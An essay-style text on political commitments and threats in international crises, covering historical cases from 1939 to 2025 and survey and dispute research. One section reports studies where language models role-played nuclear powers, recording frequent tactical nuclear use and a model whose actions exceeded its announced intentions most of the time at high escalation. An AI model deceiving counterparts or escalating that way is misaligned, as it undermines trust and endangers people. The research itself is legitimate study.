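On 31 March 1939, two weeks after German troops occupied Prague, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain gave Poland a guarantee. According to the UK Parliament record, Britain would feel bound to give Poland all the support in its power at once if any action "clearly threatened Polish independence" and the Polish government "considered it vital to resist with their national forces". Chamberlain added that France took the same position.

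Britain had left much of the decision to Warsaw. It could still dispute whether a German action "clearly" threatened Polish independence, and Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Britain would be the judge of that. But he would have found that position hard to maintain once Polish soldiers were fighting.

Few people expected Chamberlain to go so far. *What's the context* (2019), by Foreign Office historians, quotes the Soviet ambassador in London, Ivan Maisky, who could not believe that Chamberlain would make firm commitments in Eastern Europe. Six months after Britain and France had agreed at Munich to let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, a promise full of exceptions would have persuaded nobody.

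Even this promise protected only Poland's independence and did not mention its borders. *The Times* pointed out the next day that Britain had not promised to defend every inch of them. This seemed to leave room for a deal over Danzig, a largely German city that Hitler wanted and that was under League of Nations protection.

On 6 April Chamberlain announced that a permanent pact would replace the one-sided assurance. The Press Association's *New Pact* reported that, until then, the Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, had promised Britain help on the same terms. The two countries signed the pact on 25 August. Benson codes it as an unconditional deterrent alliance because it covered indirect threats as well as attacks, and so allowed Poland to act first. The published text referred to aggression by "a European power", which a secret protocol defined as Germany, so the pact did not oblige Britain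 to fight the Soviet Union when it invaded eastern Poland on 17 September.

Britain's guarantee to Poland is a doubtful example of a commitment emboldening an ally, because Poland had already rejected Hitler's demands over Danzig on 26 March, five days before Chamberlain announced the guarantee. British support may still have made a later compromise less likely. The guarantee delayed the invasion at most. Hitler had planned to invade on 26 August but called off the attack the evening before, after learning that Britain had signed a pact with Poland and that Italy would not join him. He invaded on 1 September, and Britain declared war two days later, as its guarantee required. British bombers dropped leaflets over Germany while the German army overran Poland, so British support did the Poles little good.

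### Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty

The 1949 NATO treaty specifies the trigger precisely but leaves the response open. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, and each of the others must assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The Brussels Treaty, which Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had signed a year earlier, obliged them to give "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". American senators would not accept wording in the NATO treaty that seemed to take the decision to go to war away from Congress.

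Article 5 looks like a probabilistic commitment by Benson's criteria, the kind that shows no clear deterrent effect on average. That average is a poor guide to NATO, because its members did not rely on the text alone. The United States kept hundreds of thousands of troops in Western Europe during the Cold War, and they committed Washington as its garrison in West Berlin did, even though the treaty let each member choose its response. Without those troops, that freedom would have worried the allies much more.

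That freedom has also helped to restrain members. In June 1964, when Turkey was preparing to invade Cyprus, President Lyndon Johnson warned its prime minister, İsmet İnönü, by letter that the allies had not considered whether they would be obliged to protect Turkey if the invasion led the Soviet Union to intervene. Turkey called off the invasion, though the letter damaged its relations with Washington for years. Johnson could hardly have given this warning if the treaty had promised automatic help in any war.

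NATO members first invoked Article 5 after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their contributions included sending radar aircraft to patrol American skies, a response well short of war.

### Taiwan

The United States ended its 1954 treaty with Taiwan when it recognised the government in Beijing. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which replaced the treaty, does not say whether American forces would fight. It calls any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means a matter of "grave concern" and leaves the response to the president and Congress. In Michaels's terms, this is a caution rather than a threat. Washington also says it does not support Taiwanese independence, so neither Beijing nor Taipei can be sure what the United States would do. This policy, known as strategic ambiguity, inspired Benson's book.

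Richard Haass and David Sacks argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that the United States should say openly that it would respond to a Chinese attack, because China had become so much stronger that doubt about American intentions no longer deterred it enough. The invented figures for Marland show how this could happen. Tovia would lose 40 in a war with Marland, so it stays at home if it puts the chance of Marland fighting above 43 per cent. If Tovia's army improves until it would lose only 10, that threshold rises to 75 per cent. At a loss of 5, it is about 86 per cent. The islanders start taking risks at 80 per cent, so ambiguity can no longer restrain both sides. Benson's estimates also offer the proposal some support, since a promise triggered by an attack is the kind associated with fewer disputes.

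Opponents worry about how Taipei and Beijing would react. In April 2001 President George W. Bush said the United States would do whatever it took to help Taiwan defend itself. In December 2003 he publicly rebuked Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, for appearing willing to change the status quo on his own. Bush's promise may not have encouraged Chen, who had domestic reasons for his actions, but ambiguity is supposed to discourage such behaviour. A promise that excluded a war brought on by a declaration of independence would reduce the risk, if everyone agreed on what counted as a declaration. Beijing might also see a formal promise as a break with the terms on which it established relations with Washington, and act sooner.

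A clear line would also leave gaps. If the trigger were an invasion of Taiwan, China might instead try a blockade or seize Quemoy, which Taiwan holds. A declaration would not remove all doubt either. Joshua Rovner wrote in 2021 that ambiguity is "a fact, not a policy", and no president can guarantee what a later one would do.

The long peace in the Taiwan Strait does not settle whether ambiguity deters. Benson thinks ambiguity may have helped preserve the peace, but he acknowledges that the American commitment could have had nothing to do with it. China also lacked the means to invade for most of the period.

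President Biden said several times in 2021 and 2022 that American forces would defend Taiwan, and each time his officials said that policy had not changed. *Threading the Needle* (2025) recounts that in 2025 the Trump administration spoke of preparing to "fight and win, decisively" if a crisis with China over the island broke out. Its National Security Strategy of December 2025 nevertheless kept the existing declaratory policy, so the United States entered 2026 without a public promise to fight. In a television interview the previous month, President Trump was asked whether he would order American forces to defend Taiwan. He replied that people would find out if it happened and that Xi Jinping already understood the answer, which, if true, meant that Taiwan's government was left uncertain about American intentions while China's was not.

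## Do public threats make an adversary yield or resist?

A president who publicly makes a threat he can't easily back down from gives his adversary a reason to yield. The threat may also anger the adversary, or make it harder for its leader to retreat in front of his own people. Data on real disputes suggest that firm public statements help the side making them, while survey experiments suggest that hostile words and acts make the other side's public less willing to yield.

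### Presidents who said they would not back down

The political scientist Roseanne McManus was the first to test directly, across many disputes, whether firm language is associated with success. *Fighting Words* (McManus 2014) uses content analysis, which applies fixed rules to turn text into numbers, to measure how resolute American presidents sounded during 272 militarised disputes between the United States and another country from 1950 to 2010. The United States was more likely to prevail when the president expressed more resolve, and the difference was large enough to matter in practice.

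McManus uses "statement of resolve" to mean a declaration that the country is committed to a position and will not back down. This category is broader than red lines, since it would include "The island will remain ours," which names neither a trigger nor a response. The data also cover only disputes that had already begun, so they cannot show how many challenges such statements prevented.

The association also does not prove that firm statements help a country win, because a president probably speaks more firmly when he cares more, and a country that cares more is likelier to win anyway. Suppose that Marland has 100 disputes and cares a great deal about 50 of them and little about the rest. It wins 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second, whatever its president says. He speaks firmly in 40 disputes of the first group and 10 of the second. Marland then wins 62 per cent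 of the disputes in which he spoke firmly and 38 per cent of the others, a gap of 24 points, although his words had no effect. If presidents instead speak most firmly when they face an unusually stubborn adversary, the data will make their statements look less useful than they are.

Her later book, *Statements of Resolve* (McManus, 2017), argues that adversaries also consider whether a president could carry out what he says. She found that resolved statements could coerce an adversary only if the president had enough military and political ability to follow through. Political ability includes his popularity and the views of veto players, the people whose consent he needs, such as members of Congress. A president with a large navy and a legislature opposed to war may therefore gain little from a firm speech. In Fearon's model, by contrast, visible military strength has no direct effect once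 a crisis has begun.

The pattern is consistent with adversaries listening to presidents and discounting those who can't act. But it doesn't rule out the other explanation, since a president who cares deeply but lacks the means to fight will also tend to lose. The book's case studies of the Cuban missile crisis, the Vietnam War and Ronald Reagan's dealings with the Soviet Union help distinguish the two explanations because they examine how adversaries judged the president's freedom to act.

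The setting of a statement matters too. McManus's *The Impact of Context on the Ability of Leaders to Signal Resolve* compares national speeches, scripted and unscripted exchanges with the press, remarks to narrow audiences, and campaign events. National speeches and scripted remarks to the press had the most significant association with dispute outcomes, and the effect was weaker when a president sounded firm in one setting and less firm in another. National speeches reach more people, but presidents also reserve them for the disputes they care about most, so the same doubt about cause applies.

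A threat's tone may matter as well as its setting. Yoon (2024), in *Emotion and Coercive Credibility in International Crises*, argues that a leader who shows anger seems less sensitive to losses from fighting, which makes the threat more credible. But an angry threat may also anger the other side.

### A death over the East China Sea

Provocation is hard to identify in the historical record. American support for war rose sharply after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, but the attack may have made Americans want to defend their country's honour, or it may have given them new information about Japan's ambitions. Or they may have been willing to fight all along and lacked an occasion.

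*Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) separated these explanations with survey experiments on an online sample of US citizens. Respondents read about American and Chinese military planes in the East China Sea, then said how their country should respond and what level of economic loss, military casualties and risk of war they would accept.

| What respondents read | Why the researchers included it | Result |
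|---|---|---|
| The planes nearly collide and nobody dies | Comparison group | 40% would use military force to back American claims |
| An attack on the American military | A clear hostile act | 64% would use force, and respondents would accept more economic loss, casualties and risk of war |
| The planes collide by chance and the American pilot dies | A death that says nothing new about China's intentions or strength | Respondents wanted a stronger response and would accept more economic loss |
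| An American pilot dies in a storm on a routine patrol | A death with no adversary involved | No increase in resolve on any measure |

The collision version is the most informative because respondents who read it held much the same beliefs about China's intentions and military strength as those who read about the near miss. New information about China therefore can't easily explain why they became more willing to escalate. The storm version rules out the explanation that people wanted to press on simply because their side had already lost something. After a death in the confrontation, whether from an attack or a collision, respondents gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the pilot, and less to the risk of war. Concern for America's reputation also seemed to rise, but the evidence for that was weaker.

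These results are in tension with a large literature on casualties, which Dafoe and colleagues review. In those studies, Americans usually turn against a military mission as soldiers die, and the first few deaths reduce support the most. A death may therefore harden people's resolve when they think a rival is testing their country, but discourage them when they see it as a loss in a mission they already doubted.

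Dafoe and colleagues conclude from their review of history that deaths are central to provocation. Since a red line by itself kills nobody, their experiment provides more evidence about the effects of carrying out a threat than about the effects of making one. It bears directly on compellence, where a government often has to start hurting the target to be believed.

### Hostile words

Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, tested the effect of a foreign leader's words alone. They asked American adults to judge how a president had handled a territorial dispute, and varied how the foreign leader had spoken. Respondents liked an even division best. When the foreign leader had spoken aggressively, more of them approved of a successful war, and fewer approved of a peaceful settlement that left the United States with less than half the territory. Aggressive language therefore made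 concessions more politically damaging for the president and war more politically rewarding.

In a symposium on the article, published as *War, Public Preferences, and Survey Experiments* (Wolford, McManus and colleagues, 2017), McManus called this the strongest evidence so far that tough rhetoric can backfire, and tried to reconcile it with her own findings. She suggested that citizens are more likely to hear and remember their own leader's statements than a foreign leader's. Suppose a speech by Marland's president would raise the political penalty for retreating by 20 points for both leaders if every citizen of both countries remembered it. If 60 per cent of Marlanders but only 15 per cent of Tovians remember it, the penalty rises by 12 points for Marland's president and 3 for Tovia's leader, and Marland still gains from the speech.

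Her other point builds on Sartori's argument about a reputation for honesty. Marland's president risks his reputation for honesty when he makes a threat, but Tovia's leader can give way without having lied. So a threat that binds the speaker through this reputation doesn't also bind the target.

The argument about attention is weaker when the threat names Tovia, since Tovian newspapers will probably put it on the front page. Tovia's government can also choose to draw attention to it. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that leaders in China who invoke foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A Tovian leader who wants room to comply should therefore say little about Marland's threat rather than denounce it on television.

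Phil Arena, another symposium participant, doubted that foreign rhetoric amounts to a new explanation for war. In Gottfried and Trager's experiment, which offered respondents fixed settlements, the president had a reason to prefer war only if he would very probably win and the settlement gave him very little. Arena pointed out that ordinary bargaining models also predict war in that case. He added that Gottfried and Trager had not explained why a leader who expected to win would have to choose between fighting and such a small settlement. Gottfried and Trager replied that they had never claimed rhetoric alone would decide the outcome, and they accepted that their experiment could not show whether a threat gains more in credibility than it loses by hardening the adversary.

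Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman (2023) attribute resistance partly to reactance, psychologists' term for the urge to reassert one's freedom when someone tries to take away a choice. A threat can therefore provoke resistance even without a death or an insult. If targets resist to protect their honour in front of others, secrecy should help, as it does in Kurizaki's model, where yielding is less humiliating in private. But a leader defending his freedom to choose might resent a private order just as much, and might respond better to a warning that leaves him several ways to comply.

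A target may also resist out of calculation. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* emphasises that a target may refuse because it doubts the coercer will show restraint if it complies.

### Do leaders react like survey respondents?

Leaders have advisers, secret intelligence and more experience of crises than most respondents, and they would have to live with the consequences of their decision. Public anger did not lead to war in two real incidents. Kennedy did not retaliate after the U-2 was shot down over Cuba and its pilot died. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan, much as in Dafoe and colleagues' story, except that the pilot who died was Chinese. China held the American crew for 11 days and released them after Washington sent a letter saying it was very sorry for the pilot's death.

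Two peaceful outcomes don't show that leaders are immune. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favoured striking a missile site if the Soviets shot down a plane, and Beijing insisted on an expression of regret. Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared experiments run on both political elites and ordinary people and found that the two groups usually respond similarly to the same treatment, though few such experiments can reproduce the fear of a nuclear crisis.

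Even a calm leader has a reason to refuse a concession if voters would punish him for it, and the reason is stronger if he can't change their minds. Gottfried and Trager think he often can't. They point to the Korean War, when American approval of the war fell by more than 20 points as soon as China entered it. That example also counts against the simple theory that provocation makes the public more willing to fight, because Americans became less willing just after a much more dangerous enemy had attacked their troops.

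### Russia's warnings over arms for Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Putin warned that anyone who tried to stand in its way would face consequences unlike any in their history. Russian officials issued more specific warnings over the following years as Western governments debated whether to send Ukraine each new weapon. In September 2022, for example, the foreign ministry said that if the United States supplied longer-range missiles, it would cross a red line and become a party to the conflict.

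Western governments and Ukraine crossed many of these lines. Western governments promised tanks in January 2023. The United States sent ATACMS ballistic missiles that autumn and a longer-range version in the spring of 2024, and F-16 fighters arrived that summer. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said the idea of Russian red lines had crumbled. In September Putin said that letting Ukraine fire Western long-range missiles into Russia would mean NATO countries were at war with Russia. Biden gave permission in November. Russia loosened its nuclear doctrine and fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but it did not attack a NATO member.

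Moscow may have been bluffing. Altman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2022 that the West worried too much about escalation in Ukraine. The warnings may instead have worked by slowing and limiting the aid. In March 2022 the Pentagon turned down a Polish plan to transfer MiG-29 fighters, citing an intelligence assessment that Russia might see the transfer as escalatory. In December 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States had secretly altered the rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles.

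Counting the lines that Western governments crossed does not show which of the two readings is right, because a delay can matter as much as a refusal. Suppose that, without warnings, ten kinds of weapon would all have reached Ukraine in month 6 of a 36-month war, giving a total of 300 months of use. After Russian warnings, eight arrive in month 18 and two never come, which gives 144 months. Ukraine has then lost more than half the use of the weapons, even though Western governments crossed eight of the ten lines.

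The two readings can also both be true, since Moscow could have been bluffing even if Western governments delayed. Russian records could settle the question of intent if they showed whether officials had planned attacks on NATO supply routes and what made them hold back. Without such records, Russia's restraint is ambiguous, because Russia seldom specified how it would respond and might say that the missile it fired at Dnipro was its response.

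The second point depends on why Western governments waited. Officials often had reasons other than fear of escalation, including small stocks of missiles and the time needed to train crews. The best evidence would be minutes showing which reason was decisive. It would also help to compare weapons that were equally scarce and hard to use, only some of which Moscow had warned about. The altered launchers are fairly strong evidence that the United States feared escalation, since a shortage of missiles explains why it would send few but not why it would modify the launchers. Faced with the same warnings, Britain supplied Storm Shadow cruise missiles in May 2023 while Germany withheld its comparable Taurus missile, so the warnings seem to have had most effect on governments that were already inclined to be cautious.

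The argument continued after Donald Trump returned to office. In October 2025 he considered sending Ukraine Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can reach Moscow from Ukrainian territory. Putin said this would bring a new stage of escalation. Trump held back after the two men spoke by telephone. He also said that the United States needed its Tomahawks. By the end of 2025 Ukraine had received neither Tomahawks nor Taurus missiles, and both readings were still plausible.

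### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to play leaders in simulated crises. A model can play the same crisis many times, which no government can do, but it is unclear how much models behave like people.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had pairs of models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and accidents sometimes made a chosen action more severe. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a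 copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Threats seldom made the opponent retreat. After 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included threats and alerts as well as strikes, the opponent de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. When a player used tactical nuclear weapons or went further, the opponent de-escalated 18 per cent of the time. The models had eight options for making a concession but never chose one. At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games.

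The rules encouraged this, because the player who escalated further on a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In some scenarios, a player was also told that its opportunity might not come again. Human leaders may face similar pressures, but they and their families could die in the war. The 25 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often players de-escalated after milder moves.

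Payne describes a credibility trap, in which each side responds to a believable threat by going further. In standard theory, two sides that believe each other's threats should both be careful. But when Claude played itself, each side judged the other highly credible, and the crisis still went nuclear on turn 4 and ended in a decisive victory on turn 7.

| Model playing itself | Credibility of each side | First nuclear turn | Length of game |
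|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | 1 | 9 turns |

The evidence for this trap is a single game. GPT-5.2's game against itself also had two highly credible players, but it lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing. The two games used different scenarios, one about a rising power challenging a declining one and the other about an alliance, so the difference in outcome may come from the model, the scenario or chance. Payne describes turn 4 of the Claude game as nuclear use, but the column listing the first nuclear turn seems to count signalling, because it also has an entry for the GPT-5.2 game, in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. On turn 5 a Claude player wrote that both sides had entered "nuclear signaling territory", then chose a large nuclear campaign.

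Claude was also not consistently truthful. Across the tournament, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at the highest levels it went further than it had announced 60 per cent of the time. Its opponents rated it as credible, but they could not rely on its announcements as limits on what it would do, so they had little assurance that holding back would keep them safe.

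GPT-5.2's games show how a reputation for restraint can also invite escalation. In its four games without a deadline against the other models, it usually held back, its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost every time. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, sometimes by a sudden nuclear escalation near the end. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. He also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and the companies have since released newer models.

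A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), found far less nuclear use. Experts from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which real country the model was advising and how the scenario framed the danger, and put every version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend doing nothing, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. They recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

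The two studies' results, 1.9 per cent and 20 games out of 21, are closer than they look because a game gives each player many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players together made about 32 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, 46 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from the rules, the different models, or the way each player responded to the other's last move, which can't be measured with a single question.

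Jensen and colleagues also show why one game per pairing is too few. They asked each model each question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers were the same for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A second game between two copies of Claude might therefore have ended quite differently from the first.

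## How one declaration shapes later commitments

A threat stays on the record after the crisis ends. When Marland and Tovia next quarrel, Tovia's leader and Marland's voters and officials can look up what the president said about the island, and some of them will expect him to act on it.

The old declaration can influence the new decision in three ways. It makes inaction politically riskier, since voters may punish a president who ignores a landing he had promised to resist. It also sets a standard for later responses. If Marland sank a Tovian ship last time, a diplomatic protest that might once have looked firm now looks like a retreat. And officials can come to defend the commitment for its own sake. In March 1965 John McNaughton, an American assistant secretary of defense, assigned rough weights to his country's aims in South Vietnam: 10 per cent to a better life for the South Vietnamese,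 20 per cent to keeping the territory out of Chinese hands, and 70 per cent to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage America's reputation as a guarantor. In Weinstein's terms, the commitment had changed from situational to largely non-situational.

### The commitment trap

*Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) used the term "commitment trap" for a declaration that makes a government more likely to carry out a threat it would otherwise have dropped. The paper is about American policy on chemical and biological weapons. The United States had renounced both, so it could not answer an attack in kind. Officials instead hinted at a nuclear response without promising one, a policy they called calculated ambiguity. In 1996, for example, Secretary of Defense William Perry said the response to a chemical attack would be "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating",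 but declined to say what it would be.

Sagan lists five things an adversary would consider in judging whether a president would use nuclear weapons: the interests at stake, the damage the adversary could do in return, the president's general reputation, the legitimacy of a nuclear strike, and the harm to his reputation if he made a threat and didn't follow through. A threat does little to change the adversary's view of the first four, because every leader has a motive to exaggerate them, but it does increase the harm from not following through. The extra deterrence therefore comes entirely from giving the president another reason to use nuclear weapons, and he still has that reason if the threat fails to prevent an attack.

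Sagan argues that a threat worded vaguely to leave the president a way out still commits him to some extent, because it deters an adversary only as far as the adversary thinks the president would feel bound by it. He adds that officials find it hard to stay vague. In April 1996 a Pentagon official, Harold Smith, apparently speaking on his own authority, said that only a nuclear bomb could destroy a suspected chemical weapons plant in Libya. The outcry forced the Pentagon to announce that it was not considering nuclear weapons against the plant. Two years later the head of Strategic Command, General Eugene Habiger, told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" in response to rogue states' use of weapons of mass destruction. He later tried to restore the ambiguity, but newspapers had already printed his first statement. A president might feel committed by such a remark even if he never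 approved it, because he has to consider what allies and adversaries believe his government has promised.

### Iraq in 1991

Supporters of calculated ambiguity often point to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraqi troops out of Kuwait. Buch and Sagan (2013) point out in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* that Iraq had large stocks of chemical weapons and had used them frequently in its war with Iran. Iraq did not use them against the coalition, even while losing badly.

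President George H. W. Bush had written to Saddam Hussein on 9 January that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" for certain acts, including the use of chemical or biological weapons. His secretary of state, James Baker, told the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that if Iraq used such weapons, Americans would demand vengeance and the coalition would aim to remove the regime as well as free Kuwait. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately given the impression that the United States might use tactical nuclear weapons. At Camp David in December, Bush had already ruled out using them.

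Iraqi officials said afterwards that the nuclear warning had worked. The head of Iraqi military intelligence, General Wafic al-Samarrai, said he and his colleagues had clearly told Saddam that the Americans would respond with nuclear weapons. Sagan gives three reasons to treat these claims with caution. First, Saddam could gain sympathy abroad by posing as the victim of nuclear threats. Second, it was less embarrassing at home to say he had held back to spare Iraqis a nuclear attack than to admit he had feared losing power. Third, Bush had applied the same warning to terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, yet Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets and Iraqi forces set the oil fields on fire. If the warning deterred Iraq from using chemical weapons, it is hard to explain why it failed to deter the other two acts.

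Iraqi records captured by American forces after the 2003 invasion gave researchers better evidence. In a talk summarised in the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents*, David Palkki set out the competing explanations for why Saddam did not use the weapons: he feared nuclear retaliation, he feared that Washington would decide to overthrow him, or technical problems and American air power prevented him from using them even if he wanted to. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, tested many hypotheses against the records and concluded that American and Israeli deterrence played a minimal role in Iraq's restraint towards Israel. Iraq may have had different reasons for sparing coalition troops, so this conclusion does not settle whether the warning protected them.

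The 1991 warning, whatever its effect at the time, made later threats harder to keep vague. Bush and Baker revealed in their memoirs that they had never intended to use nuclear weapons. Sagan expected future presidents to make more explicit threats because an adversary who had read the memoirs would assume that another vague threat was also a bluff. A threat that Bush never meant to carry out could therefore push one of his successors into a real commitment. In November 1998 an unnamed senior American official said that the United States would "obliterate Iraq" if Saddam even tried to use weapons of mass destruction.

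### Accidents and false warnings

A credible threat can fail even against a rational adversary. Sagan points out that the threat may come after the adversary has decided to attack. The adversary may keep its attack small, hoping to stay below the threshold for a nuclear response, or it may expect to hide its part in the attack or get someone else blamed. An attack may also happen without any leader ordering it, and Sagan argues that nuclear threats make such attacks more likely.

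A leader who fears that a nuclear strike will kill him in his capital has a reason to let officers in the field fire chemical or biological weapons without further orders. He may also tell them to fire at once if the capital is destroyed. Those officers would then have to decide, with little information and perhaps no working telephone, whether a nuclear attack had happened.

Saddam told visiting American senators in April 1990 that he had instructed base commanders to fire at Israel with whatever could reach it if an atomic bomb hit an Iraqi city and no orders arrived from above. United Nations inspectors later found evidence consistent with a more limited arrangement. A special missile unit held 25 biological and 50 chemical warheads, and Iraqi authorities said the unit had permission to use them if nuclear weapons destroyed Baghdad.

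Two explosions during the war show how such an Iraqi missile unit might have mistaken a conventional blast for a nuclear one. On 28 January 1991, American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. On 7 February, when American forces dropped a very large conventional bomb, a British commando reportedly announced over an open radio that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait".

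Some invented figures show how much accidents matter. Suppose that without a nuclear threat there is a 10 per cent chance of a deliberate chemical attack and a 1 per cent chance of an accidental one, and the president would respond to either kind with nuclear weapons one time in twenty. A nuclear threat would halve the chance of a deliberate attack, but the president would then respond to an attack with nuclear weapons one time in four.

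| | Chance of a chemical attack | Chance of nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear threat | 11% | 0.55% |
| Nuclear threat, accidents stay at 1% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Nuclear threat, accidents rise to 3% | 8% | 2% |

If the risk of an accident stays at 1 per cent, the threat lowers the chance of a chemical attack by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of nuclear use by 0.95 points. The threat is then worth making as long as a nuclear strike would do less than about five times as much harm as a chemical attack. If the threat also frightens the adversary into delegating authority, and the risk of an accident rises to 3 per cent, it is worth making only if a nuclear strike would do less than about twice as much harm. Few people would put the harm of a nuclear strike that low once they count its effect on other countries' willingness to build nuclear weapons.

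### The case for making the threat anyway

Defenders of calculated ambiguity say that a country without chemical weapons needs some response that a chemically armed dictator will fear. Many of them assume that the threat will always work, so they don't discuss what happens if it fails. David Gompert, who did consider this, argued that nuclear retaliation for a biological attack would not endanger the United States and would make anyone less likely to use such weapons again, at least against Americans. Sagan objects that other governments might react by building nuclear weapons of their own. In February 1991 Rajiv Gandhi, a former Indian prime minister, said publicly for the first time that he would support testing and deploying nuclear weapons if the United States used them in the Gulf.

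Another reply is that a vague threat doesn't commit a leader to a particular response. Martin and Sagan (2001) disagreed in *Correspondence*, a published exchange of letters, about what an American president would have to do to keep his reputation. Martin argued that failing to punish an attack would damage it, but choosing a different means of punishment would not. If he had promised only that the response would be devastating, he could keep his word with a massive conventional attack.

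A later survey experiment with 1,001 Americans supports Martin. Respondents read a scenario in which North Korea killed 650 American troops and 1,400 Japanese civilians in a chemical attack on Okinawa. In different versions, the president had previously made no threat, a vague threat modelled on official American language, or an explicit promise to use nuclear weapons. When he responded with conventional force, his approval was about the same after the vague threat as after no threat, but lower after the explicit one. After a vague threat, people approved of him less if he used nuclear weapons than if he didn't. Neither kind of threat made them more likely to want a nuclear response.

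So American voters probably wouldn't force a president to follow through on a nuclear hint, though they might make him regret an explicit promise. But Sagan also worried about what foreign governments would conclude, which the experiment didn't measure. A president who believes his reputation depends on a nuclear strike is also just as likely to order one if that belief is wrong.

Sagan proposed that the United States instead promise certain, swift and devastating conventional retaliation, which a president would be willing to carry out. He admitted that this gives up some deterrence. But an adversary would still know that the United States had nuclear weapons, and would fear them most if it planned to kill thousands of people in a city, whatever American officials had said.

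### Kennedy's line around Cuba

No president has used nuclear weapons since 1945, so Sagan took his main example of the trap from the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy secretly taped the White House discussions on 4 September 1962 in which he and his advisers drafted his warning about Soviet missiles. *The Presidential Recordings*, edited by Naftali and Zelikow (2001), includes these discussions.

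Their main concern that day was domestic politics. Republican senators were accusing the administration of hiding a Soviet missile base in Cuba. An American spy plane had photographed eight anti-aircraft missile sites there on 29 August, and Kennedy expected the news to leak within days. He wanted to announce it himself and say how he would respond.

An early draft said that a "significant offensive capability" in Cuban hands would warrant immediate action. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was uneasy because Cuba already had 16 Soviet fighter aircraft that someone might call offensive. He also worried that the statement could be "used as a lever by elements of the Congress and of the public" unless the government knew exactly what it would do. His colleagues did not agree on what it would do. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said a preliminary analysis gave him the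 feeling that the United States would not have to act even if the Soviets installed nuclear missiles, while Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, thought the United States would have to act in that case.

The president's brother Robert, the attorney general, wanted the warning to name surface-to-surface missiles. He thought the Soviets would probably install them sooner or later, and that a clear warning would make this much harder. Rusk feared naming them would cause an unjustified panic. He also thought more general language would make it easier for Moscow to hold back without losing prestige.

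In the final version, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Statement on Cuba*, Kennedy named ground-to-ground missiles but kept Rusk's vague warning of what would follow. Coleman recounts in *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* that Kennedy was blunter at a press conference nine days later, promising to do "whatever must be done" if the build-up became offensive. Kennedy had announced the red line before his advisers agreed on whether they would need to enforce it.

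Kennedy seems to have thought he wouldn't have to act on his warning. An account quoted by the JFK Library (2007) says he was surprised in October because he had perhaps too readily accepted his experts' judgement that putting nuclear missiles in Cuba would be inconsistent with Soviet policy. Robert Kennedy recalled that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, also assured him on 4 September that it would never happen. Robert Kennedy said he doubted this and suggested a public warning. The tape records him arguing for a specific warning before that meeting. But the warning came too late to prevent the shipment because, as Naftali and Zelikow note, the missiles were already at sea.

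A spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Two days later, Kennedy told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. Sagan also quotes a speech that Kennedy's staff drafted in case he decided to bomb the sites. In it, Kennedy would have said that one purpose of the attack was to make clear that "the United States means what it says".

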